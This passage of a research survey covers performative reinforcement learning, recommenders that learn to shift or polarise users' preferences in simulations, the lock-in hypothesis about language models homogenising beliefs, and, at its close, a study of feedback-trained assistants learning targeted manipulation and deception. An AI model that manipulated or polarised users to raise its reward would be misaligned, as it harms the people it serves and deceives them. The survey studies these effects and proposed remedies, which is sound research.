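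### Stable and optimal policies

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem a mathematical form. In their framework, the rewards and transition probabilities depend on the policy in use, so each policy π has its own Markov decision process:

$$M(\pi) = \langle S, A, P_\pi, r_\pi, \gamma \rangle$$

For a video app, r_π might be how long people watch each kind of clip once they are used to π. Let $V^{\pi}_{\pi'}$ be the expected discounted reward from running π among people who are used to π′. The two policies differ just after an update, when people whose habits formed under the old version, π′, start using the new version, π.

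A policy is *performatively optimal* if it earns the most once people have adjusted to it. It is *performatively stable* if no other policy would earn more among people who are already used to it. In symbols, with "arg max" standing for the policies that give the highest value:

$$\pi_{\text{optimal}} \in \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\pi} \qquad\qquad \pi_{\text{stable}} \in \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\pi_{\text{stable}}}$$

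An optimal policy is the best one after accounting for how people would change under each policy, whereas a stable policy only has to be the best for people as they are under that policy. A company that retrains from a stable policy can therefore get the same policy back, because no other policy looks better in its data.

Consider a made-up app that can show calm or heated clips and counts minutes of viewing per clip as its reward.

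| What viewers are used to | Minutes for a calm clip | Minutes for a heated clip |
|---|---|---|
| Calm clips | 6 | 5 |
| Heated clips | 3 | 4 |

Showing only calm clips is stable, because viewers who are accustomed to calm clips watch them for 6 minutes each and heated ones for 5. Showing only heated clips is also stable, because viewers who are accustomed to heated clips watch them for 4 minutes each and calm ones for 3. But only showing calm clips is optimal, since it gets 6 minutes of viewing per clip rather than 4. If the company starts with heated clips, its data will always show that viewers watch heated clips for longer, so retraining will never move it to calm ones, however much more of the same kind of data it collects.

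A short A/B test gives the same wrong answer. Suppose tastes change steadily over 12 weeks. Viewers who switch to calm clips start at 3 minutes and pass 4 only after four weeks. A two-week test would show them averaging 3.25 minutes against 4 for everyone else, and the company would reject the better policy. The test would have to run for more than eight weeks before the average over its whole length favoured calm clips.

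Changing the feed cautiously doesn't solve this either. Suppose viewers watch a calm clip for 6 − 3h minutes and a heated one for 5 − h minutes, where h is the share of heated clips they are used to. If the company makes a tenth of the feed calm and waits for tastes to settle, average viewing rises from 4 minutes to only 4.02. The change in these viewers is reversible, since they would come to prefer calm clips again if the company showed them for long enough.

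"Optimal" here means only that the policy earns the most reward. If viewers who had become used to heated clips watched them for 8 minutes, showing heated clips would be optimal, regardless of how the clips affected the viewers. Performative optimality depends on the reactions of people the policy has already changed, so it has the same weakness as real-time reward in Bob's case.

An optimal policy can also be unstable, as Mandal and colleagues show in an example with one state and two actions, *a* and *b*. If a policy takes *a* with probability θ, then *a* gives a reward of ½ − εθ and *b* gives ½ + εθ, where ε is a small positive number. Taking *a* occasionally therefore makes *b* more rewarding, much as a travel clip refreshed the viewer who was tired of cookery. The best policy takes *a* on a quarter of steps and averages ½ + ε/8 per step. But *b* then gives a higher reward than *a*, so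 retraining drops *a* altogether and the average falls to ½. The loss is small in this example, less than 1/32 per step for the values of ε that the authors allow.

### When retraining settles down

Mandal and colleagues proved that retraining converges under certain conditions if each round includes a penalty, or *regulariser*. They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure* d(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that it takes action a in state s. In round t, the learner chooses the next occupancy measure by solving

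$$\max_{d} \; \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, r_t(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert d \rVert^2$$

where d has to be achievable under the current transition probabilities. The second term penalises a policy for concentrating on a few states and actions. With a larger λ, a change in people's reactions has less effect on the next policy.

The theorem also needs a *sensitivity assumption*, which limits how strongly the environment responds to the policy:

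$$\lVert r_d - r_{d'} \rVert \le \varepsilon_r \lVert d - d' \rVert \qquad \lVert P_d - P_{d'} \rVert \le \varepsilon_p \lVert d - d' \rVert$$

If λ is above the threshold

$$\lambda^* = \frac{12\, S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r + 5 S \varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

where S is now the number of states, then retraining converges from any starting point to a policy that is stable for the penalised objective. Convergence is fast. With γ at 0.9 and λ at twice the threshold, 22 rounds are enough to bring the occupancy measure within 0.1 of its final value.

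The video app, treated as a myopic learner with a single state, shows what the penalty does. Without a penalty, the app moves to all calm clips if viewers are used to a feed less than half heated, and to all heated clips if they are used to more than half. With the penalty, each retraining divides the distance from an even mix by λ. At λ = 2, an all-heated feed becomes 75% heated, then 62.5%, and approaches 50%, where viewers average 4.5 minutes, up from 4. But the penalty favours variety whether or not variety is the better policy, so an app that started with only calm clips would also end up at the even mix, and its average would fall from 6 minutes to 4.5.

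Any λ above 1 is enough for convergence here, while the theorem's formula gives a threshold of about 54. General bounds are normally conservative, but the factor of (1 − γ)⁴ makes this threshold much higher over long horizons, where slow influence on people matters most. Moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises it 10,000-fold. A penalty that strong may leave the reward with little effect on what the system learns.

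For people, the sensitivity assumption means that a small change in the feed changes their reactions at most proportionately. The assumption would fail if one more gambling clip sent someone back to betting, or if a rumour took off once enough people had seen it. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024), which describes the assumption in much the same way, extends the convergence theorem to problems with very many states, provided that a limited set of known features describes the rewards and transitions. This brings the theory closer to real feeds, which have too many possible viewing histories to list, but it still relies on a sensitivity assumption.

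Mandal and colleagues tested their methods on a small grid, where one agent steers a shared character towards a goal and others can override its moves. The other agents stand in for the adapting environment. Retraining never settled when these agents responded too abruptly to changes in the steering agent's policy, and when they responded more smoothly, it settled only if the penalty was strong enough.

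### Slower environments and other goals

In the original framework the environment depends only on the current policy, so restoring an old version of a feed would immediately restore the audience's old behavior. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) lets the environment depend on the previous environment as well, so people who meet a new feed still respond partly as they did to the old one. A company can retrain after every round, or keep each policy for several rounds so that people have time to adjust. The paper's algorithm also keeps each policy for several rounds, but it trains on data from several of them and so needs less new data from each. In the paper's simulations it converged significantly faster than the other two approaches.

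Waiting longer before retraining doesn't help the app that shows heated clips, because the extra data comes from people who are used to them. The framework also assumes that if a policy stays in use, the environment approaches a limit that doesn't depend on where it started. It therefore doesn't cover a viewer who permanently loses trust in the news. Only experiments on people can show how long such changes last.

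In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (October 2025), Chen and Huang present an algorithm that searches directly for the optimal policy. It varies the current policy slightly in many pairs of opposite directions and measures the reward each variation earns in the environment that variation produces. It uses the differences to estimate which direction raises the reward after the environment adjusts, then takes a small step that way. Chen and Huang prove that this gets as close as desired to the optimal policy if the environment responds smoothly, every state comes up often enough, and the regulariser is strong compared with the environment's response.

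They tested the new algorithm on a simulation with five states and four actions, in which an action's reward equals the probability that the policy takes it. Always taking the same action therefore earns four times as much as choosing at random. Ordinary retraining started from random choice and stayed there because all four actions had the same reward, while the new algorithm improved. The proof doesn't cover this improvement. Because the four actions are interchangeable, no small change to the random policy raises its reward, to a first approximation. Under the theorem's conditions, any such policy would already be optimal, and since this one isn't, the simulation doesn't meet those conditions.

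The main obstacle to using the method with people is the number of trials. The test used 401 steps with 1,000 pairs of variations at each step, or 802,000 evaluations. A laptop finished the whole experiment in about 110 minutes. With people, each evaluation would require a group to live with one variation until their habits settled.

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, September 2026) examines what is possible without the sensitivity assumption, which is hard to verify and can fail when other agents respond abruptly. Mandal considers a system that draws a policy at random from a *mixture* of policies at the start of each episode. The mixture is *globally stable* if no single policy would earn more reward on average in the environments that the drawn policies produce. It is *locally stable* if moving all of its policies slightly towards any other policy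 would not increase the average reward, to a first approximation.

Mandal gives an algorithm that approaches local stability in any environment, however abruptly it responds. Global stability is harder to reach, as his counterexample shows. The learner must survive a chain of stages by choosing between a safe and a risky action, and the environment sets which action is safe to make the current policy do worse. With ten stages and a risky action that always fails, a policy that chooses at random each time survives about once in 1,000 attempts. A policy that always takes the same action would survive half the time if each action were equally likely to be the safe one, but small changes to the random policy don't reveal this advantage. Mandal proves that in environments of this kind some mixtures come arbitrarily close to local stability, but every mixture falls short of global stability by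 at least a fixed amount. Earlier work had shown, though, that mixtures remove the need for a sensitivity assumption for prediction without changing transitions.

He can guarantee approximate global stability if the transition probabilities always stay within a distance ε_P of some fixed reference, even if they change abruptly within that range. The remaining gap can be as large as γε_P/(1 − γ)³, plus a term that shrinks with more rounds. With γ at 0.9 and ε_P at 0.01, that is 9 points out of a maximum possible return of 10. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the policy barely affects the transitions or the horizon is short. He also proves that some gap is unavoidable when the learner has limited data.

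The 2026 paper contains no experiments, and the three methods above were tested only on small synthetic problems. Local and global stability also don't solve the original problem, since showing only heated clips in the video app passes both tests.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, apply the idea of a retraining loop to people's beliefs. A language model learns from people's writing and reactions, repeats what it learned when talking to millions of users, and then learns from those users again. They hypothesise that this loop will eventually make a population confident of false beliefs that are hard to dislodge. This differs from reward lock-in, where an objective preserves one person's initial preferences.

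In their mathematical model, one language model and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Everyone gets a fresh, noisy measurement at each step. People see the language model's current belief but not one another's, and the language model sees everyone's. Each belief has a *precision*, which measures how confident its holder is. The precisions follow the rule

$$q_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + W q_t$$

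where p is the precision that each participant's own measurements justify, q is the precision after taking in other beliefs, and W holds the weights they give one another. The language model gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the language model's belief a weight λ₂.

People mistakenly treat the language model as an independent source. One person's measurement enters the model's belief, returns to that person as apparent confirmation, and enters the model's belief again with more confidence. Each round trip multiplies the confidence gained from this repeated counting by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is above 1, that confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so errors in the first few measurements outweigh everything that people measure later. In numerical runs, beliefs converged on the truth when the product was 0.9, but when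 it was 1.1, all 15 runs converged on a wrong value.

With 100 people, the threshold requires weights of 0.1 in each direction, which the authors call a weak condition. But whether it is weak depends heavily on how the weights change with population size. If the language model averaged people's beliefs, giving each a weight of 1/(N − 1), the product would be λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the language model more than themselves. The authors acknowledge that trust tends to fall as groups grow.

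The theorem also proves the final belief "false" only in the sense that it will not be exactly right. If many people make independent errors, these largely cancel out and the group may lock in an answer close to the truth, but a misconception that most people share at the start would not cancel out. The model also leaves out fact-checking and sources of knowledge other than users, and the paper lists both as forces against lock-in.

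Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, on four topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that read all their opinions and announced a summary. The simulated people believed the authority had expertise, although it knew only what they had told it. They revised their views each round according to an assigned level of trust.

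Opinions converged on all four topics, ending near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Opinions on the legacy of the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg began in two camps, averaging near 0.5, and were clustered tightly around 0.9 after 200 rounds. The result held across eight runs. It shows that the loop can produce agreement without new information, but the set-up makes agreement likely. One model played every part, the agents had instructions to consult the authority and update their opinions, and no outside evidence contradicted the authority. The authors want later simulations to include such evidence, to test whether the beliefs are locked in enough to resist it.

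### Diversity in WildChat messages

The real-world test uses WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and GPT models on a website that mirrored ChatGPT for about a year. Qiu and colleagues used language models to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the bottom and broad groups at the top. To measure the diversity of a set of messages, they took random pairs of concepts from it and found the smallest group containing both. The messages count as diverse if that group is usually large. Their main analysis covers only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

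On this main measure, diversity fell over time among GPT-4 conversations but rose among GPT-3.5 conversations. The stronger evidence comes from the dates when the website switched to a new GPT version. The researchers used a *regression kink design*, fitting separate curves before and after each date and testing whether the slope changed. Most outside influences change smoothly, so a sudden change in slope on the day of a switch suggests that the switch caused it. At all three dates with enough data, the slope for the main measure fell by a statistically significant amount. For the switch to GPT-3.5-turbo-0125, other measures of diversity gave weak or opposite results.

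This method detects a change in the trend, which is weaker than the "sudden but sustained drops" that the paper's abstract describes. To check whether individuals changed, the authors also followed heavy users, between 181 and 272 of them depending on the measure. They estimated how each version update affected a user's diversity, controlling for time, language and other factors. Dividing their estimates by the standard deviation of the variation that the regression leaves unexplained puts the six measures on a common scale:

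| Measure of diversity | Change per update, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Tree measure, all messages | −0.04 | 0.50 |
| Tree measure, without repeated templates | −0.04 | 0.35 |
| Tree measure, value-laden concepts (main measure) | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Depth in the tree, value-laden concepts | −0.001 | 0.98 |
| Spread across topics, value-laden concepts | −0.14 | 0.035 |
| Difference between conversations, value-laden concepts | −0.14 | 0.030 |

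All six estimates are negative, but only two are statistically significant, and the estimate for the main measure is not. Neither of the two would remain significant after a standard correction for six tests, although that correction is strict when the measures overlap as much as these do. The effects are small, at most about a seventh of a standard deviation per update, but they could add up over many updates.

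A new version may differ from the old one in skill, style, speed and willingness to discuss politics, as well as in what it has learned from recent users. If it refused more political questions, people might ask fewer of them, and diversity would fall without anyone's beliefs changing. The kink design can separate the effect of a switch from slow trends, but it can't show which of these differences caused the effect. Two of the three new versions also carry the same date stamp, 0125, so they may not be two independent tests.

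The measure also tests the hypothesis only indirectly, because it records which subjects people raise, whereas lock-in concerns what they believe about them. Two users who take opposite sides on abortion may mention the same concepts, and a user with fixed opinions may ask about dozens of subjects. OpenAI may not have trained on the WildChat conversations at all, so the analysis also depends on WildChat's users being similar to ChatGPT's users in general. They may not be, since they chose to use a free mirror site.

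Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why diversity fell. They propose randomised experiments, which companies could run on their own chatbots and outside researchers could approximate with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. The most direct test would be to randomly assign people to one of two versions of a chatbot that differ only in whether the training data included recent users' conversations, then ask them what they believe.

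## Simulations with users written by hand

An experiment of that kind needs a company's cooperation or many volunteers, and beliefs may take months to change. A simulation avoids both problems. The researcher writes rules for how a user's tastes respond to what a system shows, trains an ordinary learning algorithm on that user, and checks whether the algorithm learns to shift the tastes. Bob's example proves that the best policy influences him but leaves open whether training would find that policy, which a simulation can test.

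Researchers can also read a simulated user's tastes directly at every step. As with a game, they can reset the user, and a harmful policy hurts nobody. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) adds practical reasons for simulation: outsiders have little access to companies' data, and studies of real feedback loops cover short periods and are hard to reproduce.

According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), researchers either take the rules for simulated users from existing literature or learn them from data. Much of that literature is about opinion dynamics, or how people's opinions change as they interact. In the French–DeGroot model, for example, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of the current opinions of the people she is connected to. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System and Users' Opinions* (2025) combines opinion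 models with a recommender. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) instead uses rules from psychology, such as mere exposure (people tend to like things more after seeing them often) and hedonic adaptation (things tend to please or annoy people less as they get used to them).

### How a training loop can reveal an incentive

A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learner does the latter. Auto-induced distributional shift is any change in a system's input data that the system itself causes. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the collisions it predicts.

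Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance, and *hidden* if the learner would not pick up that behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. A myopic click predictor has a hidden incentive to change its audience, because its training never connects the article it shows today with the readers it has tomorrow. They asked whether changing the training method could *reveal* the incentive while the reward stayed the same.

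They built very small environments to check this and called them unit tests, after the programmer's term for a check of one small piece of code. In one, a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1, much as switching to a travel clip lost a few seconds and gained more on the next clip. Always cooperating earns 0 per step, while always defecting earns −½. A learner with γ at 0 should still defect, since only the current reward counts. Cooperation is a failure in this test because it stands for giving up reward now to change the environment, which a myopic learner isn't supposed to do.

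An ordinary algorithm with γ at 0 almost always passed. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still myopic and the rewards were the same, but with large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often cooperated.

A short calculation shows why. If a learner cooperates with probability p, its expected reward at a typical step is

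$$p - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p - 1)$$

where the first p comes from having cooperated on the previous step. The total rises with p, so choosing learners by their latest reward favours those that have been cooperating. No learner gets credit for the later effects of its own moves, but the comparison between learners includes those effects. Managers who keep whichever version of a feed has the best three-month figures are running a similar outer loop by hand.

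A companion test found the same pattern of results in a prediction task where a deliberately bad guess about one number made another number easier to predict at the next step.

Krueger and colleagues also found failures without any outer loop. They used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it, and again set γ to 0. In 10 of 30 runs the learner cooperated most of the time, and the behaviour persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. The learner usually repeats its last move, so most of its rewards for cooperating come after cooperation, and most of its rewards for defecting come after defection. That makes cooperation look about as good as defection. The researchers got this result only by fixing the first state and giving the learner an invented memory of a bad defection. Without that setup, the learner always came to defect. The result is therefore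 weak evidence about how often such failures occur, but it shows that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

Their remedy is *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so a learner that gives up reward to improve its environment leaves the benefit to a competitor. In the unit tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without population-based training. The main exception was a population of ten with replacement after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

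The researchers then simulated a simple news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict which article a reader will click, and it puts one article at the top of the page. That type of reader then becomes more interested in the article's topic, whatever the topic is, and becomes more or less likely to return, depending on how much the topic already interested them. Readers change under any recommender, so the experiment tests only whether population-based training makes them change more.

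It did. Predictions became accurate sooner, the mix of readers and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. In a typical run, one type of reader made up almost the whole audience after a few hundred steps. These recommenders caused more change than ordinary ones of the same accuracy only when they were right more than 60% of the time. When they were less accurate, they caused less change than ordinary ones. The results held as long as the audience began as a roughly even mix and readers came and went faster than their interests changed.

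Context swapping had no noticeable effect on how far or how fast the readers changed under population-based training. Without population-based training, it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment, because the copies drift apart and a good recommendation in one may be poor in another. A company could divide its users into similar groups and rotate versions of a feed among them, but those groups could drift apart too.

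### A recommender that learned to polarise its users

Companies rarely train recommenders with population-based methods, so it was unclear how far this result applied to the reinforcement learning they use. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023; first released in 2021) addressed this question with a formal definition and a new simulation.

In one example, two students have each clicked on the same three articles about campus politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the photographs. The system's records of the students are identical, but only the first is likely to click on an article about national politics. A causal diagram of recommendation therefore needs a variable for the interests that the records don't capture. It also needs an arrow from each recommendation to that variable, because what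 people read can change what interests them. This creates a path from recommendations to hidden interests to later clicks, and so to reward.

User tampering is *learnable* if the system can earn more reward by acting through that path. A system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations couldn't change anyone's interests. Only a simulation can provide that world, because a company can't retrain its system on people whose interests are unaffected by recommendations.

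Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish this from tampering with the reward function, because the system still counts clicks correctly and only the person's reactions change. The distinction matters because several proposed remedies for reward tampering assume that what the system observes does not depend on the person's true preferences. A recommender can't meet this assumption, since it learns what to recommend from clicks, which do depend on those preferences. Another remedy would reward the system for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts, but this risks the reward lock-in described earlier.

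In the simulation, the system recommends 30 political posts to one of five users, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. It earns one point per click, with γ at 0.999. These are the users' initial chances of clicking:

| Simulated user | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
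| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

A post from the opposing side makes users more partisan. It multiplies their chance of clicking on their own side's posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the chance capped at 75%. Centrists aren't affected. The rule simplifies a research finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. The system isn't given the percentages or the rule, only how many posts of each kind it has shown and how many the user clicked.

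The authors trained the system with a simple form of Q-learning, without a neural network, because it provably converges on the best policy. A more modern version might have failed to find a tampering policy even if it was the best one.

With the two left-wing users, the trained policy had three phases. For about the first quarter of the posts, it showed mostly left-wing and centrist material, which revealed the type of user. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing posts to the users, who were now more left-wing than before. Right-wing users got the same pattern with left and right swapped. Centrists got recommendations that matched their initial tastes, which suggests that the policy polarised users only where this increased its reward.

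For the strong-left user, each right-wing post brings 0.3 fewer expected clicks than a left-wing one at her initial rates. Showing her seven of them would lose 2.1 clicks, but if they raised her click rate on left-wing posts to the ceiling, the last 15 left-wing posts would bring 11.25 clicks instead of 6. The same three phases appeared with users the system wasn't trained on, such as one who clicked on half of all left-wing posts and almost nothing else.

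A much cruder policy, which showed random posts for the first third of the episode and then only posts from whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained their system several times, and it always learned to tamper, so they conclude that training can favour an unsafe policy even when a safer one would earn about as much. The cruder policy isn't entirely safe, though. Ten random posts include about three from the opposing side, so it polarises users by accident and gains some of the same benefit.

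The authors say their environment is far simpler than a real platform, and they call for simulations with more sources, longer episodes and users who also change for other reasons. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* followed up their work by rewarding agents for manipulating users' political beliefs, to study what someone might do on purpose. The thesis isn't meant to prove that this happens now, or even that current methods could do it.

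### Learning the rules from logs

In both of these studies the researchers decided how users change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed learning this from a platform's records instead, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They aimed to predict how a new recommender would change people before anyone deployed it.

The records contain the lists of items each user saw and the item she chose from each list. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from her history. To train it, the researchers convert those preferences into predicted choices and compare them with her actual choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they use the recommender to pick the next list, sample a choice from the network's predictions, add both to the history and repeat. Many such runs give a range of possible futures for that user.

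Researchers have to assume how users' preferences lead to choices, because the records never show preferences directly. Carroll and colleagues consider an assumption of this kind almost unavoidable. In their tests, a moderately wrong assumption did little damage, while a worse one made both the estimated preferences and the predicted choices less accurate. The errors in predicted choices would give a company some warning that its assumption was wrong.

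The forecast still doesn't say which changes are bad. The paper avoids defining that and instead lists some *safe shifts*, meaning changes in preferences that the designers are willing to trust. It then measures how far a policy takes people from them:

$$D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top} u_t^{\pi} - x_t^{\top} u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here x_t is the feature vector of the item the user chooses at step t under policy π, u_t^π is her preferences at that step, and u_t^safe is what her preferences would have been under a safe shift. The dot product of an item and a preference vector is the item's value to a person with those preferences. D therefore measures how much more the user values her choices than she would have under a safe shift. For example, D is large if a feed has led someone to love heated clips that she would otherwise have found tiresome.

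The paper uses two safe shifts: no change from the initial preferences, and the *natural* shift, which is ideally how a user's tastes would develop if she could see everything available and choose freely. Nobody can observe that, so the paper uses the preferences she would develop with a random feed instead.

Ordinary engagement with both penalties added can be rearranged into a weighted sum of three scores for each choice: its value to the person as she is now, as she was at the start, and as she would be with a random feed. The eight objectives compared earlier include each score separately, as real-time, initial and natural shifts reward. The authors describe the combination as hedging their bets.

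The method was tested on simulated users because checking it requires knowing their real preferences. Preferences are points on a circle, and everyone starts near 130°. Users take on whatever tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, a rule adapted from economics. Users with preferences at 80° or 270° choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them, especially at 270°. With a random feed, most users drift towards 80°. Reinforcement learning drives users towards 270°, and the myopic recommender does so less strongly.

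| Value of the chosen items to | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Penalised myopic | Penalised reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user as she is | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| The user as she was at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| The user with a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Measured by the sum, reinforcement learning did 35% worse than the myopic recommender, which did 40% worse than penalised reinforcement learning. The last comparison is partly circular, since the penalised system was trained on the same sum used to score it. The rows above the sum are more informative. Ordinary reinforcement learning got the most engagement by showing people things their earlier selves would not have valued at all. The penalty removed that effect, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. The paper calls this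 drop slight, but a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree.

The penalised system's choices were also worth more under the users' initial preferences than under their current ones, 6.21 against 5.28. D is therefore negative, so it isn't strictly a distance, and the objective can reward a policy for satisfying users' initial preferences.

Those figures come from training and testing directly on the simulated users. A company would have only the learned model, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the experiment with it. Penalised reinforcement learning still scored far better than ordinary reinforcement learning. But the model estimated a sum of 7.17 for the ordinary policy, whose true sum was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised policy was 15.15, close to the true sum of 15.52. The model was thus less accurate for the riskier policy, and it made that policy look safer than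 it was.

Real logs might make this worse. Half of the training histories came from a recommender that picked at random among many kinds of list, and the other half came from one close to the random feed used as the baseline. A platform's own logs come mostly from recommenders built to increase engagement, and few users have ever had anything like a random feed. The authors hope that companies have used enough different recommenders over the years to provide the variety the model needs.

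### Harmless changes and the choice of baseline

Ashton and Franklin's objection applies here, since any fixed baseline will penalise some harmless or welcome changes. Someone who comes to love jazz through her feed has moved away from both her initial tastes and the tastes she would probably have developed with a random feed.

Carroll and colleagues accept that no list of safe shifts will be complete and that their method will penalise some safe policies. They defend the metric as a cautious first filter, and say that a policy with a high D needs further investigation. They also point out that the usual alternative, training only on engagement, is not neutral, because it puts no penalty on changing someone's preferences. The defence of the metric as a first filter is stronger for evaluation than for training, because an evaluator can look at a flagged policy and decide that the jazz is fine,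 but during training the penalty discourages the recommendation without any such review.

A random feed isn't neutral either, since it reflects whatever people happen to upload. In the simulation, it moved users far from where they started. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also measures influence against a baseline policy, and notes that the appropriate baseline depends partly on culture and a person's stage of development. It proposes limits on how much and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. Where researchers can't observe preferences, it suggests comparing what people would choose in the same situation under each policy.

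### How much depends on the written rules

These simulations show that ordinary training methods can find a strategy of influence if people respond as the simulation's rules specify, but they can't show that people do. Different simulations also use conflicting rules. Suppose a recommender shows a right-wing post to a left-wing reader. In the news environment of Krueger and colleagues, interest in a topic always rises after exposure, so she would become more interested in right-wing posts. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's rule, she would become more attached to left-wing ones. A policy that exploits one rule would fail or backfire under the other.

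Both rules have some support. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that seeing a false news story even once makes people more likely to believe it, and Kasirzadeh and Evans cite the work on opposing views. Real readers probably respond in both ways, depending on the person and the post. The middle phase of unwelcome posts, the most striking part of the learned polarising policy, follows directly from the rule Kasirzadeh and Evans chose. Carroll and colleagues likewise say they designed their environment so that reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate.

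The sizes of the effects are therefore weak evidence about any real platform. The comparisons between training methods are more useful, because the users stay the same while the method changes. Failed remedies are also informative: context swapping didn't work in a very simple news environment, which is a reason to doubt it in a complicated one. A remedy that succeeds in a simple environment may work only under the rules that the environment's designers wrote.

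### Comparing simulated users with real histories

Researchers rarely check hand-written users against real ones. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, tested 14 versions of common rules, such as "take the top two", for deciding what a simulated user picks from a list. They used the film ratings of 2,461 people from 2008 to 2010, simulated the last two of those years month by month, and compared the results with what each person had actually rated.

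No rule suited most people. The most successful rule was the best fit for only 19% to 26% of users, depending on the recommender. With one of the better recommenders, choosing the best rule for each person improved the match in film genres only from 0.873 to 0.878, where 1 is a perfect match. This measure isn't very sensitive. It includes the films that people had rated before the simulation began, and even a recommender that picked films at random scored up to 0.864. A stricter test was whether a simulated month contained at least one film that the person really rated in that month. No combination passed it more than about 4% of the time.

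These rules describe how people choose but leave out how their tastes change. In *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes* (2025), the same researchers tested whether a user model that fits someone now would still fit years later. They used the listening histories of 1,262 people aged 12 to 25 from the music service Last.fm. The model assumes that people favour genres they have played often or recently, and the researchers tuned the balance between frequency and recency for each person on six months of data. They then used the model to simulate four more years, retraining the recommender every week on the simulated choices.

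Real listeners moved away from their early tastes over the years, and the younger they were, the further they moved. The 13-year-olds changed almost immediately. The simulated listeners drifted too, but age had no overall effect on how far they went. On average, they drifted less than the real listeners with one of the two recommenders and more with the other. The model did not fully capture how much more the youngest listeners changed, which is a serious error when measuring a recommender's influence, because it could make ordinary growing up look like an effect of the recommendations.

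Simulations of political opinion have been checked this way even less. *D-MODD* (2026) says that few models of opinion change have been calibrated on records of real behaviour over time. It measures how likely users of a large online social network were to move from one opinion to another, and builds a model from those probabilities instead of an invented rule. But the probabilities depend on a user's previous opinion, not on what the feed showed her, so the model can't show how a different feed would have changed her opinion.

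*A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (2026) comes closer to measuring the reinforcement these simulations assume. It uses real choice histories to estimate how a person's past choices affect the next one, and reports how uncertain each estimate is. In its film data, people with a past comedy share of 82/99 had a strong estimated preference for comedy, with a narrow margin of error. At 49/99, the preference was weaker and the margin wider. The paper leaves preferences that shift over time to later work. It is also hard to separate habit from taste using such histories, since someone who has watched mostly comedies may have grown to like them or liked them all along.

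## Language models trained on simulated users

The simulated users in the previous section could do little more than pick an item from a list. People who talk to a chatbot explain their situation, answer questions and react to the wording of each reply. Nobody can write rules for all of that by hand, so researchers now often have a second language model play the user. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) used such simulated users to test whether an assistant trained to earn a thumbs up would learn to manipulate people.

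Companies usually train assistants on the judgments of paid annotators. Ordinary users' reactions are free and much more numerous, and they reflect the satisfaction that keeps people using a product. But unlike an annotator, a user may have told the assistant a lot about herself, and the assistant can use that information.

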